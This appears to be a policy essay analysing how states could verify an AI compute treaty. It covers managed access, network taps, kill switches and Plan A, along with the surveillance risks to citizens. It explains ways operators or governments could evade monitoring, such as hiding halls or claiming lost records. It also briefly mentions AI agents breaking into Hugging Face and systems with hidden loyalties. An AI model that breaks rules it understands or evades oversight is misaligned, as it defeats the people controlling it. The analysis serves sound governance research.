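Inspectors can check a training run while seeing very little of it, whereas foreign reviewers cannot judge a prosecution without seeing the case file. Machines can do part of the checking and reveal only what the parties agreed on beforehand. If each inspection did less harm, a closed state might accept more of them, and an open state's companies would have less to lose.

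### Managed access

Under managed access, the host and the inspectors agree on what the inspectors need to see, and the host may cover the rest. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows this in challenge inspections, where the host can shroud equipment, log off computers and ask the inspectors to pick a limited number of buildings to enter. If the host gives them less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to address their suspicion in some other way. At a data centre, the host might hide customers' names and turn off screens while inspectors counted chips.

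Daley proposes an intermediary secretariat run by both governments. It would receive narrow reports of chip use, compare them with chip inventories, and ask for managed access only when the evidence suggested a violation. Fewer inspectors would then visit State A's many compliant sites, whichever rule the treaty used to divide routine visits.

Managed access mainly helps a state that has secrets unrelated to the treaty. In the earlier example, State B refused any inspection with more than a 0.6 chance of finding a covert programme, while State A needed 0.75. Suppose State B, if allowed to cover equipment, would accept inspections that have a 0.8 chance when nothing is covered. If the covers reduce that chance by a twentieth, to 0.76, a treaty is possible. If they reduce it by a fifth, to 0.64, the chance is still too low for State A.

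It also matters who chooses which halls inspectors enter. If a site has 40 halls and four hold undeclared chips, inspectors who may enter any ten have about a 70 per cent chance of finding at least one of the four. If the host may first close any four halls, it can close those four, and the inspectors will find nothing. A closed state could therefore defeat managed access by calling those halls military. Inspectors would see that the halls were closed but could not tell whether they held undeclared chips or unrelated secrets.

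Managed access costs little and needs no new hardware. But governments have avoided requesting challenge inspections of countries backed by a great power, so the Chemical Weapons Convention offers little evidence of how managed access would work between the United States and China.

### Reports that reveal only compliance

Monitoring hardware could go further and keep inspectors away from the data. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* describes a design in which taps on every cable between a cluster and the outside world compute a hash, or short fingerprint, of everything that passes. The inspectors receive the hashes, and the operator keeps the data. Later the inspectors pick some hashes, and the operator has to produce the data behind them. If the operator has changed that data, the hashes won't match.

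The data then go into a sealed facility that checks them and releases an answer. Under the scheme in *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, both sides agree on the answer's format in advance and need to trust only simple analogue components that each can inspect. Repeated computation and cross-checks make up for the lack of a trusted processor. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* separates the equipment that collects evidence from the equipment that evaluates it, and runs the evaluation on machines with no outside connection.

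Random sampling lets inspectors detect a smuggled model with very little disclosure. Suppose a cluster sends out a million 100-megabyte records a month and inspectors ask for 1,000 of them at random. Smuggling out a secretly trained one-terabyte model would take 10,000 records, or 1 per cent of the month's total. The chance that inspectors would pick none of those is about one in 23,000. Spreading the model over ten months would not help, because the inspectors would also have ten months of samples.

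The rules for missing data matter as much as the cryptography, because a cheating operator's best chance is to claim that the incriminating records were lost. If honest operators lose one record in 1,000, inspectors will be missing about one sample in a typical month, so the treaty would have to allow for a few. With a limit of five a month, an operator that spread work on its model over ten months would have about an 85 per cent chance of never exceeding the limit. If inspectors instead allowed no more than 17 missing samples over the whole ten months, they would catch the operator about 70 per cent of the time and wrongly accuse an honest one about once in 70 cases.

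Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that taps at the outer edge of a data centre would cost less than 0.01 per cent of the data centre's cost, or under $150,000 for a site with $1.5 billion of chips. Taps on the much heavier traffic between the chips would show training more directly, but operators would probably have to introduce them in phases. An outer tap can also miss information hidden in the timing of messages or in unused parts of their headers, so *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* proposes adding a gateway to erase such signals.

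The technology is still at an early stage. In summer 2026 the engineering firm Amodo was building a pilot on a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips, according to Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. A rack holds a few dozen chips, while an average site in State A holds 50,000. That summer the start-up Lucid Computing was running a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring and publishes the results, including failures.

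Another approach builds the checks into the hardware. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024) proposes a secure processor beside each AI chip that checks every job against rules that several governments have signed. The memo argues that because the check happens locally, a treaty would need no chip registry, location tracking or human inspectors. That would remove much of the information that a host government could use against its own population. But chips without the processor would escape the checks, and finding them would take a registry or inspectors. In 2024 the components ranged from level 2 to level 6 on a standard scale of technical readiness, and convincing prototypes were hoped for by the end of 2025.

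These designs protect a company's secrets from foreigners much better than they protect its customers from their own government. The operator has to store the original data to answer the inspectors' requests. In State B, the police could demand that archive, and the treaty would give them reason to expect it to be complete.

Reducing disclosure also lowers confidence in State B more than in State A. Suppose it cuts the inspectors' chance of finding a covert programme from 0.5 to 0.3 in both countries. After a year in which no violations are found, the estimated probability that State A is cheating would be about 3 per cent instead of 2, because leaks there would still expose most violations. For State B, it would be 15 per cent instead of 11.

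### Letting the inspected side check the inspectors

A government that accepts monitoring will want to know whether the equipment collects more than the treaty allows. Daley proposes a test he calls filterability: the inspected party should be able to verify what the monitors collected, kept and disclosed, without relying on the inspectors' promise to ignore everything else.

This addresses both Beijing's complaint about backdoors and an American laboratory's fear for its methods. Passing the test would be hard, because a rival can combine reports that are harmless on their own. If a site reported every day whether it was training a model, the rival would learn when each run began and ended, and could guess when the next model would appear. Monthly reports would reveal less and would still arrive about halfway through a 58-day run. Quarterly reports might arrive after the run had ended.

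Daley wants testers to measure how much leaks when someone repeats a query or combines the answers with other data. He notes that researchers have measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but he calls it conjecture that a whole monitoring system could pass his test against a hostile state. The test also could not limit what intelligence agencies infer from satellites or their own spies.

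In a closed state, the inspected party's right to check what was reported could do harm. If State B's government held the right, officials could see exactly what each private company had reported. If the right covered tips from employees, it would expose the informants. Daley applies the requirement to designated monitoring channels, and a treaty would need to keep interviews and whistleblowers outside those channels. Companies could instead hold the right for their own data, though a company in State B might have to share what it learned with the government.

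### Six layers of checking

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and four colleagues, describes six largely independent layers of verification. Each could in principle verify compliance by itself, so a failure in one need not ruin the rest.

| Layer | Main attraction | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Clearest view of what chips do | Needs chips that both sides trust |
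| Network taps between chips | Can be added to existing chips | Strongest versions need new hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Can be added to existing chips | Needs trusted computers to analyse the readings |
| Whistleblower programmes | Simple, and could start soon | Depends on how many insiders know, and on their loyalty |
| Interviews with staff | Simple and has precedents | Accomplices may lie well |
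| National intelligence | Needs no consent | Hard for other countries to check |

The scheme proposed by Baker and his colleagues covers only work that uses thousands of chips for several months, so it excludes small users. They drew on 18 expert interviews and published the paper without formal peer review. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives a similar but shorter list, with human audits, software, hardware and whistleblower protection.

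The layers that could start soonest would work worst in a closed society. Suppose that each layer has a 0.3 chance of exposing a covert programme, except that whistleblowers and interviews expose nothing in State B. With all six layers working independently, the chance of detection is 0.88 in State A and 0.76 in State B, just enough to deter both. But Baker and his colleagues expect that states could get around the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. With only the other three, the chance is 0.66 in A and 0.3 in B, a much wider gap.

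The layers may also fail together. A hidden building would have no monitoring taps or power meters, and its chips might lack the security features or stay offline. A foreign government would then depend on its spies, and the chance of detection in State B would again be 0.3.

### What could be ready in five years

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from Oxford's Martin School by Harack, Trager and colleagues, estimates which agreements states could verify now and which would need preparation.

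| Agreement | Verifiable today | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Pool AI resources for a shared project | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computation in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

They chose pessimistic assumptions so that their conclusions would hold even under unfavorable conditions. They assume that developers will be able to train large models across many scattered sites with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms will quickly let developers do more with small amounts of computing. They also assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for their most secret work, and that future treaties may have to cover that use.

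The reference case belongs in the table's third row. Verification in this case would need purpose-built monitoring hardware in data centres and a "mutually verified" data centre, whose machines and software both governments have examined. Each side could send it secret code and data and receive only the agreed result. If it worked, American companies would not have to show their code to a Chinese inspector, and a Chinese military laboratory could prove a claim without admitting inspectors.

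Some country still has to host the centre. If it were in State B, that government would control the power supply and the guards. A neutral country would be safer, but American and Chinese companies would then have to send their secrets abroad, and the American chemical weapons law already forbids sending samples abroad. Building one centre in each country would keep the secrets at home, but each side would then depend on seals and cameras in the other's centre.

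Harack and colleagues conclude that if small sites can train a dangerous model together, rules and verification must reach small data centres too. That would leave a closed state fewer places to hide training, but it would also bring more universities and small firms under observation.

### Plan A

The most detailed scheme for the United States and China is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. The group presents it in *AI 2040* as a recommendation, not a prediction. The two governments would take joint control of the supply of new chips and trace existing ones, of which the group thinks they could find 98.5 per cent. They would then move all the chips to licensed sites that auditors from both countries could inspect.

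Each state would regulate its own companies and the other states would check the results, with no global regulator. This would ease the legal problem in State A, because its companies would deal with their own government and courts. State B's companies would also deal with their own government, which would learn a great deal about them.

Under Plan A, data centres used for training would publish their activity logs, including how developers trained each model, while those serving customers would stay private, as Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, explained in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Publishing the logs would make a Chinese training site as visible as an American one, but the United States would give away more because it has the leading laboratories. Kokotajlo intends this because he wants other companies and countries to catch up. Astral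 Codex Ten suggests that an enforced tie would appeal to China for the same reason.

New data centres might also be built in third countries. In Kokotajlo's example, the United States builds in Mongolia and China builds in Canada. If the deal collapsed, each country could destroy the other's new chips without attacking the other's homeland, or disable them with a kill switch it controlled. Both would then have roughly the computing power they had before the agreement.

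Siting abroad also protects best against interference by State B's government, because its police could not secretly disconnect a sensor or copy customer records in Canada. But Beijing would worry that American intelligence could get the records. Washington might object to Kokotajlo's example of Mongolia for a similar reason, since Mongolia borders China.

Kill switches would be unequal if one country built faster. Suppose State A added five million chips after the deal and State B added one million. State B could then disable five times as much computing as State A could, although State A would keep its original lead. A government might also threaten to use its switch in an unrelated dispute.

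Kokotajlo's group puts the cost of the first verification hardware at single-digit billions of dollars, plus 0.1 to 1 per cent of the cost of each new data centre. For a site with $1.5 billion of chips, that percentage comes to $1.5 million to $15 million before counting the building. Astral Codex Ten reports that the technology could be ready in one to two years. But Amodo, which is developing part of it, graded only four of the 17 pieces of engineering its approach needs as active, according to *Fides*, an open-source test version of one component. Most of the others had not started or were not on track.

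Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the plan goes from immature prototypes to worldwide enforcement in about three years. He also argues that it only moves the need for trust, because the parties would still have to trust the first declarations, the monitoring equipment, the inspectors and whoever settled disputes, and each would have to believe that the other was not using inspections to spy. With a closed state, the first declaration is the most doubtful of these, since chips left out of it are never audited.

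The group itself gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. That would let engineers test the equipment before a treaty depended on it, though American companies would carry the whole burden in the meantime. As a smaller step, Washington could now use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures, as IFP recommends.

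### Safeguards against the host government

Most of these designs assume that the danger comes from the other country. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* distinguishes the direct effect of chip rules, which it guesses is a price rise of a few per cent, from the growth of state power that enforcement can justify. It gives the example of the ban on cocaine, which led to no-knock raids and stop-and-frisk searches. Safeguards against host capture have to prevent that growth of state power in a country where nobody can sue the police.

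Monitoring equipment could encrypt its records with a key divided between State A, State B and the secretariat, so that any two of them could open the records together. Neither government alone could read the records or block an investigation. Baker and his colleagues similarly want several parties to approve any action that restricts chips. But State B could get the data without breaking the encryption, by ordering a cloud company to copy its customers' data before they reached the monitoring equipment, and nobody abroad would notice. Divided keys are more useful for kill switches and licences, because a chip's owner would at least notice if it stopped without the agreed signatures.

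**Data kept out of national agencies.** The sensors could send encrypted records straight to the secretariat, and operators could delete the originals once inspectors had taken their samples. If inspectors sampled within 30 days, an operator would hold one month of records instead of years. But if someone escaped State B and reported a violation from six months earlier, the evidence would be gone. A closed host could also keep secret copies, which inspectors might find in a surprise audit, but only if they knew which police computer to search.

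A high threshold, such as 10^26 operations, would exempt almost all individuals. Someone renting eight H100s continuously would need about 990 years to reach it, so an official could not plausibly claim that the treaty required her name. The treaty could also forbid governments from citing it to collect data on anyone below the threshold. State B could still pass a stricter domestic law, but foreigners would probably learn of it because thousands of companies would need to know the rule. The larger danger is that the parties would lower the threshold as algorithms improved.

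A treaty could make its monitoring powers expire every five years unless both countries renewed them. If parliaments decided on renewal, State A would hold a real debate, while State B's vote would probably be a formality. State B could also copy the powers into ordinary law before they expired. An expiry date built into the chips would be harder to evade. The flexHEG memo proposes rules that the parties renew with periodic joint signatures, but the designers would have to decide what the chips do when the signatures stop. If the chips keep running, verification ends, and a violator can wait for the expiry date. If they shut down, either government can cut off computing for hospitals and newspapers by refusing to sign.

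A treaty could give any person or company flagged by monitoring the right to learn the reasons and appeal to a tribunal outside the host country. People in State A would use this right, but State B's government could fail to notify those flagged or punish those who complained, and outsiders would see only that complaints were rare. If one in 20 flagged customers appealed in State A and none did in State B for several years, that would be some evidence of interference. The tribunal would have reason to ask why, though it could not identify anyone who had stayed silent. Appeals should not hold up inspections, because 50,000 chips can cross the illustrative threshold in 58 days, which is shorter than a 60-day delay.

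Monitoring might even help curb state surveillance. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* suggests that records of a data centre's traffic could prove that nobody was using its models for banned purposes such as domestic mass surveillance. State B's government would have little reason to agree to such a check. The check would also have to examine what people do with models, the most revealing information a treaty could collect.

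### Where the weaknesses remain

Many of the remaining weaknesses are more serious in State B, because finding them depends on someone inside the country being able to notice them and speak up.

| Problem | Design | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections expose unrelated secrets | Managed access | The host can cover the rooms that matter |
| Inspectors could copy code and customer data | Hashed records and a sealed checking facility | The host government can seize the originals |
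| Monitors may collect more than agreed | Daley's filterability test | Officials may learn what private companies reported |
| Few insiders speak out in a closed state | Chip features, taps and sensors | The technology is unfinished, and hidden sites may lack it |
| Neither side trusts the other's computers | Mutually verified data centre | One government must host and guard it |
| A host can disconnect monitors at home | Sites in third countries | The rival gains leverage, and both capitals may refuse |
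| One laboratory's secrecy hides violations | Published training logs | The leading country gives away more |
| Officials use treaty data against citizens | Divided keys and early deletion | Copies made before encryption, and lost evidence |
| Rules spread to ordinary users | High threshold and expiry dates | Better algorithms push the threshold down |
| Monitoring flags innocent people | Appeal to a foreign tribunal | People in a closed state may be afraid to use it |

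## Whether an unequal burden is a reason to refuse a treaty

A treaty with all of these weaknesses could still be better than none, even for the side that carries more of the burden. Suppose inspections do 3 units of harm to State A and 1 to State B, and each gains 5 units from knowing more about the other. State A ends up 2 units better off and State B 4. State A would be foolish to refuse the treaty because B gains more, unless it cared more about its position relative to B than about its own gain.

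The stronger argument for refusal concerns harm, not fairness:

1. An AI treaty works only if monitoring is strong enough to catch a government that wants to cheat.
2. Monitoring that strong gives governments lasting power over people, and authoritarian governments would abuse it most.
3. The harm from that power is greater than the harm the treaty would prevent.

Therefore, states should refuse the treaty.

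How strong the monitoring must be depends on what the treaty forbids. The record of counter-terrorism law makes the claim about abuse plausible, at least where courts are weak. The claim about harm is the hardest to judge, because governments may gain much of the same power without a treaty. Dodge and Hochberg also want Washington to refuse a treaty, but mainly because they expect China to cheat.

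### Fears of an endless pause

In 2023 tens of thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a pause in training more powerful AI. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher (not the Peter Barnett who helped draft MIRI's treaty), worried that a pause would never end. He estimated a 10 to 50 per cent chance that legal restrictions with no fixed end date would delay advanced AI by more than ten years. Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear energy was supposed to last three months but became part of a permanent phase-out. An AI pause might be even harder to lift, because nobody knows how to prove that a new system is safe.

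Barnett thought that a long pause would eventually require something like a global police state. Any country that left could become immensely rich, and governments have failed to stop even tax havens, which offer much smaller rewards. Training would also keep getting cheaper. Barnett noted that the price of computation had halved every two to three years and that, in one study of computer vision, better algorithms had halved the computation needed for a given result about every nine months. If both trends continued, a training run that cost $100 million would cost about $600 ten years later, and monitors would have to watch nearly everybody.

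A treaty could slow those trends. If it froze chip prices and slowed algorithmic progress so much that the required computation halved only every three years, the same run would still cost about $10 million after ten years, and monitors could concentrate on companies and governments. But slowing algorithmic progress would mean restricting researchers, which is also a form of control over individuals.

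Barnett thought that a global police state would be better than a clearly imminent AI catastrophe, but that the evidence for such a catastrophe was too weak. He was encouraged that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, seemed to understand human morality about as well as an ordinary adult. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 make this less reassuring, since a system can understand a rule and still break it. But the break-in doesn't show that a catastrophe is imminent.

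One reader replied to Barnett that people and states would give up a pause before they accepted totalitarianism. That may be true if they face the choice all at once, but the German example suggests they might instead extend a temporary measure several times, with a reasonable argument each time.

Nora Belrose, another AI researcher, argued the same year that governments would probably never agree to a worldwide pause, and that enforcing one would create an unacceptable risk of permanent tyranny. She expected a more realistic pause to cover only some countries and to let chip development continue. If the price-performance of chips kept doubling every two and a half years, it would be 16 times higher after a decade. Lifting the pause could then cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities, with little time to correct mistakes.

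These arguments are much weaker against the reference case, which does not cap training, so no stock of unused computing power would build up and leaving the treaty would not make a country rich. Barnett himself was sympathetic to licences for deploying powerful AI systems.

### The dispute over Plan A

Plan A, a scheme for jointly inspected data centres, revived the argument in July 2026. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) objects that the plan's network taps would give governments physical access to what people ask AI systems and what the systems answer. It argues that this would expose nearly everything people do, because the plan forecasts that almost the entire economy will run on AI.

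Plan A does include "zero data retention", under which AI companies would not store users' prompts. But it would limit full protection to computing power equal to 100,000 H100s worldwide. Another 100 million H100-equivalents would have partial protection, and up to 100 billion would have none. If all of that computing power were in use, about one-millionth of it would have full protection. The plan would also ban new advanced open-weight models, which users can download and run on their own machines.

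The critic's best point is that governments could drop Plan A's privacy rules and keep the rest. Each country could disable the other's chips if the other broke the deal, but a country that kept its citizens' prompts would face no similar penalty. If Washington and Beijing both wanted to read prompts, neither would have a reason to complain about the other. The critic called the privacy protections "a hope, which is not a plan". A commenter added that governments negotiating a plan to spread power would always prefer a similar one that let them keep it.

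One of Plan A's authors answered that surveillance would be worse under most of the alternatives. thezvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* summarises the alternatives. The United States could sabotage its rivals to gain time (Plan B), spend its existing lead on safety (Plan C), race to superintelligence (Plan D), or join a complete shutdown (Plan S). The Plan A author conceded that a shutdown might involve less surveillance. Under the other three, fewer companies and countries would have leading AI systems, and the public would know less about how companies had trained them.

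The author also wrote that Plan A would still work without the ban on open-weight models and with zero data retention for far more users. If so, negotiators could leave out the plan's most intrusive features and still have verification. The author accepted that the two governments might start with Plan A and later switch to a more authoritarian version, but thought this could happen under any plan.

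Séb Krier, who works at an AI company and once worked for the British government, objected that Plan A's safeguards would catch a country that broke the deal but not officials who abused it. He also thought the plan put too much weight on the danger from powerful companies, since states had caused more of history's horrors. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* (2026), the AI Futures Project answered that the American government can already see inside data centres if it wants to, and that a president can use emergency production laws to commandeer a company or export controls to block a model's release. Plan A's taps would let foreign governments and the public see what Washington can already see.

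This answer equates a power that a government could use with equipment that is always running. Officials who want a company's records now usually have to make a demand that the company can fight in court, and a permanent tap could remove that step. Publishing how companies train their models would help outsiders find a system with hidden loyalties, as the blog Planned Obsolescence points out, but it would not show whether officials were reading users' prompts. In the discussion that followed, one of the plan's authors acknowledged that greater government involvement was a downside for anyone who expected governments to behave badly.

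Astral Codex Ten compared the chip rules to American controls on medicines such as Xanax. Manufacturers and pharmacies register with the government and accept inspections, and most people are unaffected. However, pharmacies also record each sale in a database that doctors across the state can read, so the system does keep records on individual patients. The blog also called the open-weight ban a real loss of freedom, and raised the worry that a less idealistic government might adopt the parts of Plan A that concentrate power and skip the parts that spread it.

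### Whether monitoring can stop at the data centre

Advocates of a halt argue that monitoring need not affect ordinary people if it starts soon. According to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from If Anyone Builds It, governments could probably find and inspect every relevant data centre as long as training a leading model takes more than 100,000 chips, with little effect on consumer hardware. Even a site inside a mountain that generated its own electricity would be hard to hide, because it would need about one tanker of diesel a day to run 10,000 chips and 20 tankers a day to run 200,000.

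Supporters of a treaty often compare AI verification with nuclear inspections. Critics reply that uranium has two main uses, bombs and electricity, so inspectors can control it without monitoring people who use electricity. AI chips do many kinds of work for many people, and checking how they are used can mean looking at that work. The comparison is fair for counting chips and finding large training runs, but not for enforcing limits on what people do with finished models.

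The advocates' own proposals also go beyond large data centres. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, for example, includes research bans and a 16-chip limit.

A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A wanted tighter limits on research than the plan proposed, with advanced AI knowledge restricted to people with security clearances and sharing it made a serious crime. One of the plan's authors replied that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Either approach could affect individuals. Secrecy would require governments to police researchers, while openness could spread methods for training dangerous models on small clusters, and governments might then want to monitor those clusters.

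Cheaper training has been used to argue both for and against an early treaty. Barnett thought it would make a long pause impossible without extreme surveillance. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that governments should act while dangerous training still needs huge facilities, because later measures would restrict personal freedom more.

### What would happen without a treaty

Refusing a treaty would not stop governments from monitoring AI. In January 2026 the Trump administration introduced identity checks and physical security requirements for chip buyers, as part of a policy on selling some chips to China. According to Astral Codex Ten, Washington also temporarily banned Anthropic's model Claude Fable, and allowed its release only after the company promised more safeguards against hacking and terrorism.

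Companies already watch what users write as well. OpenAI banned a user's account over violent posts before he killed eight people in a shooting in Canada in February 2026. About a dozen employees had discussed whether to tell the police, but the company decided not to. After the shooting, Canada's AI minister summoned its executives. Companies will probably report more users after this.

AI also makes existing forms of surveillance easier, and these don't depend on a treaty. Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026) cites research in which language models identified people on a large scale from supposedly anonymous data. It also notes that governments sometimes avoid limits on domestic surveillance by buying commercially available information.

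A race could take this further, because a government that feared falling behind would have reason to classify training methods, vet laboratory staff and take control of the laboratories. In *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario by the AI Futures Project, the leading American company and parts of the government gradually merge. According to 80,000 Hours, the scenario ends in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. It shows how such a merger could happen but is not evidence that it will. Its authors now advocate a treaty.

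If American laboratories became more secretive, employees and journalists would also expose fewer violations. State A might then lose some of the openness that made its promises easier to believe, even if it had never admitted an inspector.

| | No treaty | Declaration of large runs | Strict cap or halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Open state** | Keeps its secrets and perhaps its lead, but its laboratories may come under government control | Risks some trade secrets, but learns more about its rival and can keep its lead | Gives up much of its lead and may have to monitor small clusters and researchers |
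| **Closed state** | Admits no inspectors, but may face a rival that is pulling ahead | Admits some inspectors and gains better records of its own companies | Slows its rival and gains a reason to control research and private computing |
| **Closed state's citizens** | Face surveillance AI with no outside limits, but may still run models at home | See little change, since few of them come near the threshold | May lose private computing, but face less risk from more powerful AI |

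A democracy that refuses a treaty limited to very large training runs does little to protect citizens of the closed state, because their government can already demand records from its companies. A strict halt that covered private computers could hurt them much more. It might also protect them from a dangerous AI system that they would have no say over, whether it was built in their own country or abroad.

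### Where the two sides disagree

The argument for refusal often compares a treaty with a world in which governments gain no new power. Suppose, with invented figures, that a treaty would cut the chance of an AI catastrophe from 10 per cent to 7 per cent. The chance of lasting tyranny, which we count as equally bad, would be 7 per cent under the treaty. If there were no risk of tyranny without the treaty, signing it would remove 3 percentage points of risk and add 7, so refusing would be sensible. But if an AI race without the treaty carried a 5 per cent risk of tyranny, signing would remove 3 points and add only 2, so the treaty would be worth signing.

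The result changes again if AI is less dangerous. If the chance of catastrophe were 2 per cent and the treaty again removed three-tenths of that risk, it would prevent only 0.6 of a percentage point, less than the 2 points it added to the risk of tyranny. Scher and colleagues say that many experts put the risk of human extinction from future AI at around 10 per cent, but no experiment can confirm such a figure. thezvi, who thinks superintelligence is likely to arrive soon, agrees that people who do not expect it soon should oppose Plan A.

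The risk also grows the longer the monitoring lasts. If monitoring had a 0.2 per cent chance each year of turning into permanent repression, the risk would be about 1 per cent after five years, 2 per cent after ten and nearly 10 per cent after 50. Plan A would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, while Scher and colleagues think a halt might have to last for decades. A short treaty is less dangerous but helps only if people use the extra time well. Belrose feared that safety research would suffer if researchers could not test their ideas on newer models. Plan A would partly address this by letting capabilities rise gradually.

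Governments might also abandon the treaty before it did much good. Friedman points out that monitoring can reveal a violation but cannot give either government a reason to stay in the agreement as technology, leaders and the balance of power change. The treaty might then have strengthened domestic surveillance without gaining much time.

Refusing a treaty is most attractive to people who expect democracies to stay ahead in AI and use their lead well, but that lead may be short. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The critic of Plan A puts the American lead at about eight months and is unsure whether it will grow. China already leads in batteries, power plants and industrial robots, which the critic thinks may make Beijing too confident to accept such an invasive deal. If China is likely to catch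 up anyway, a democracy that refuses a treaty to protect its lead may lose both the lead and the chance of inspections.

If AI began improving itself very quickly, a lead of a few months could become an overwhelming advantage, as Planned Obsolescence notes. That would make an American lead more valuable, but the power would initially belong to one company or to whoever controlled it. A president with sole control of such a system might be able to ignore Congress and the courts. Americans would then have reason to fear their own government's victory as well as China's.

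A treaty does not have to end the American lead, however. Planned Obsolescence acknowledges that Plan A's publication rules would eliminate a large part of it, but the reference case has no such rules. An American government that wanted to stay ahead could, without contradicting itself, reject Plan A and agree to declare large training runs.
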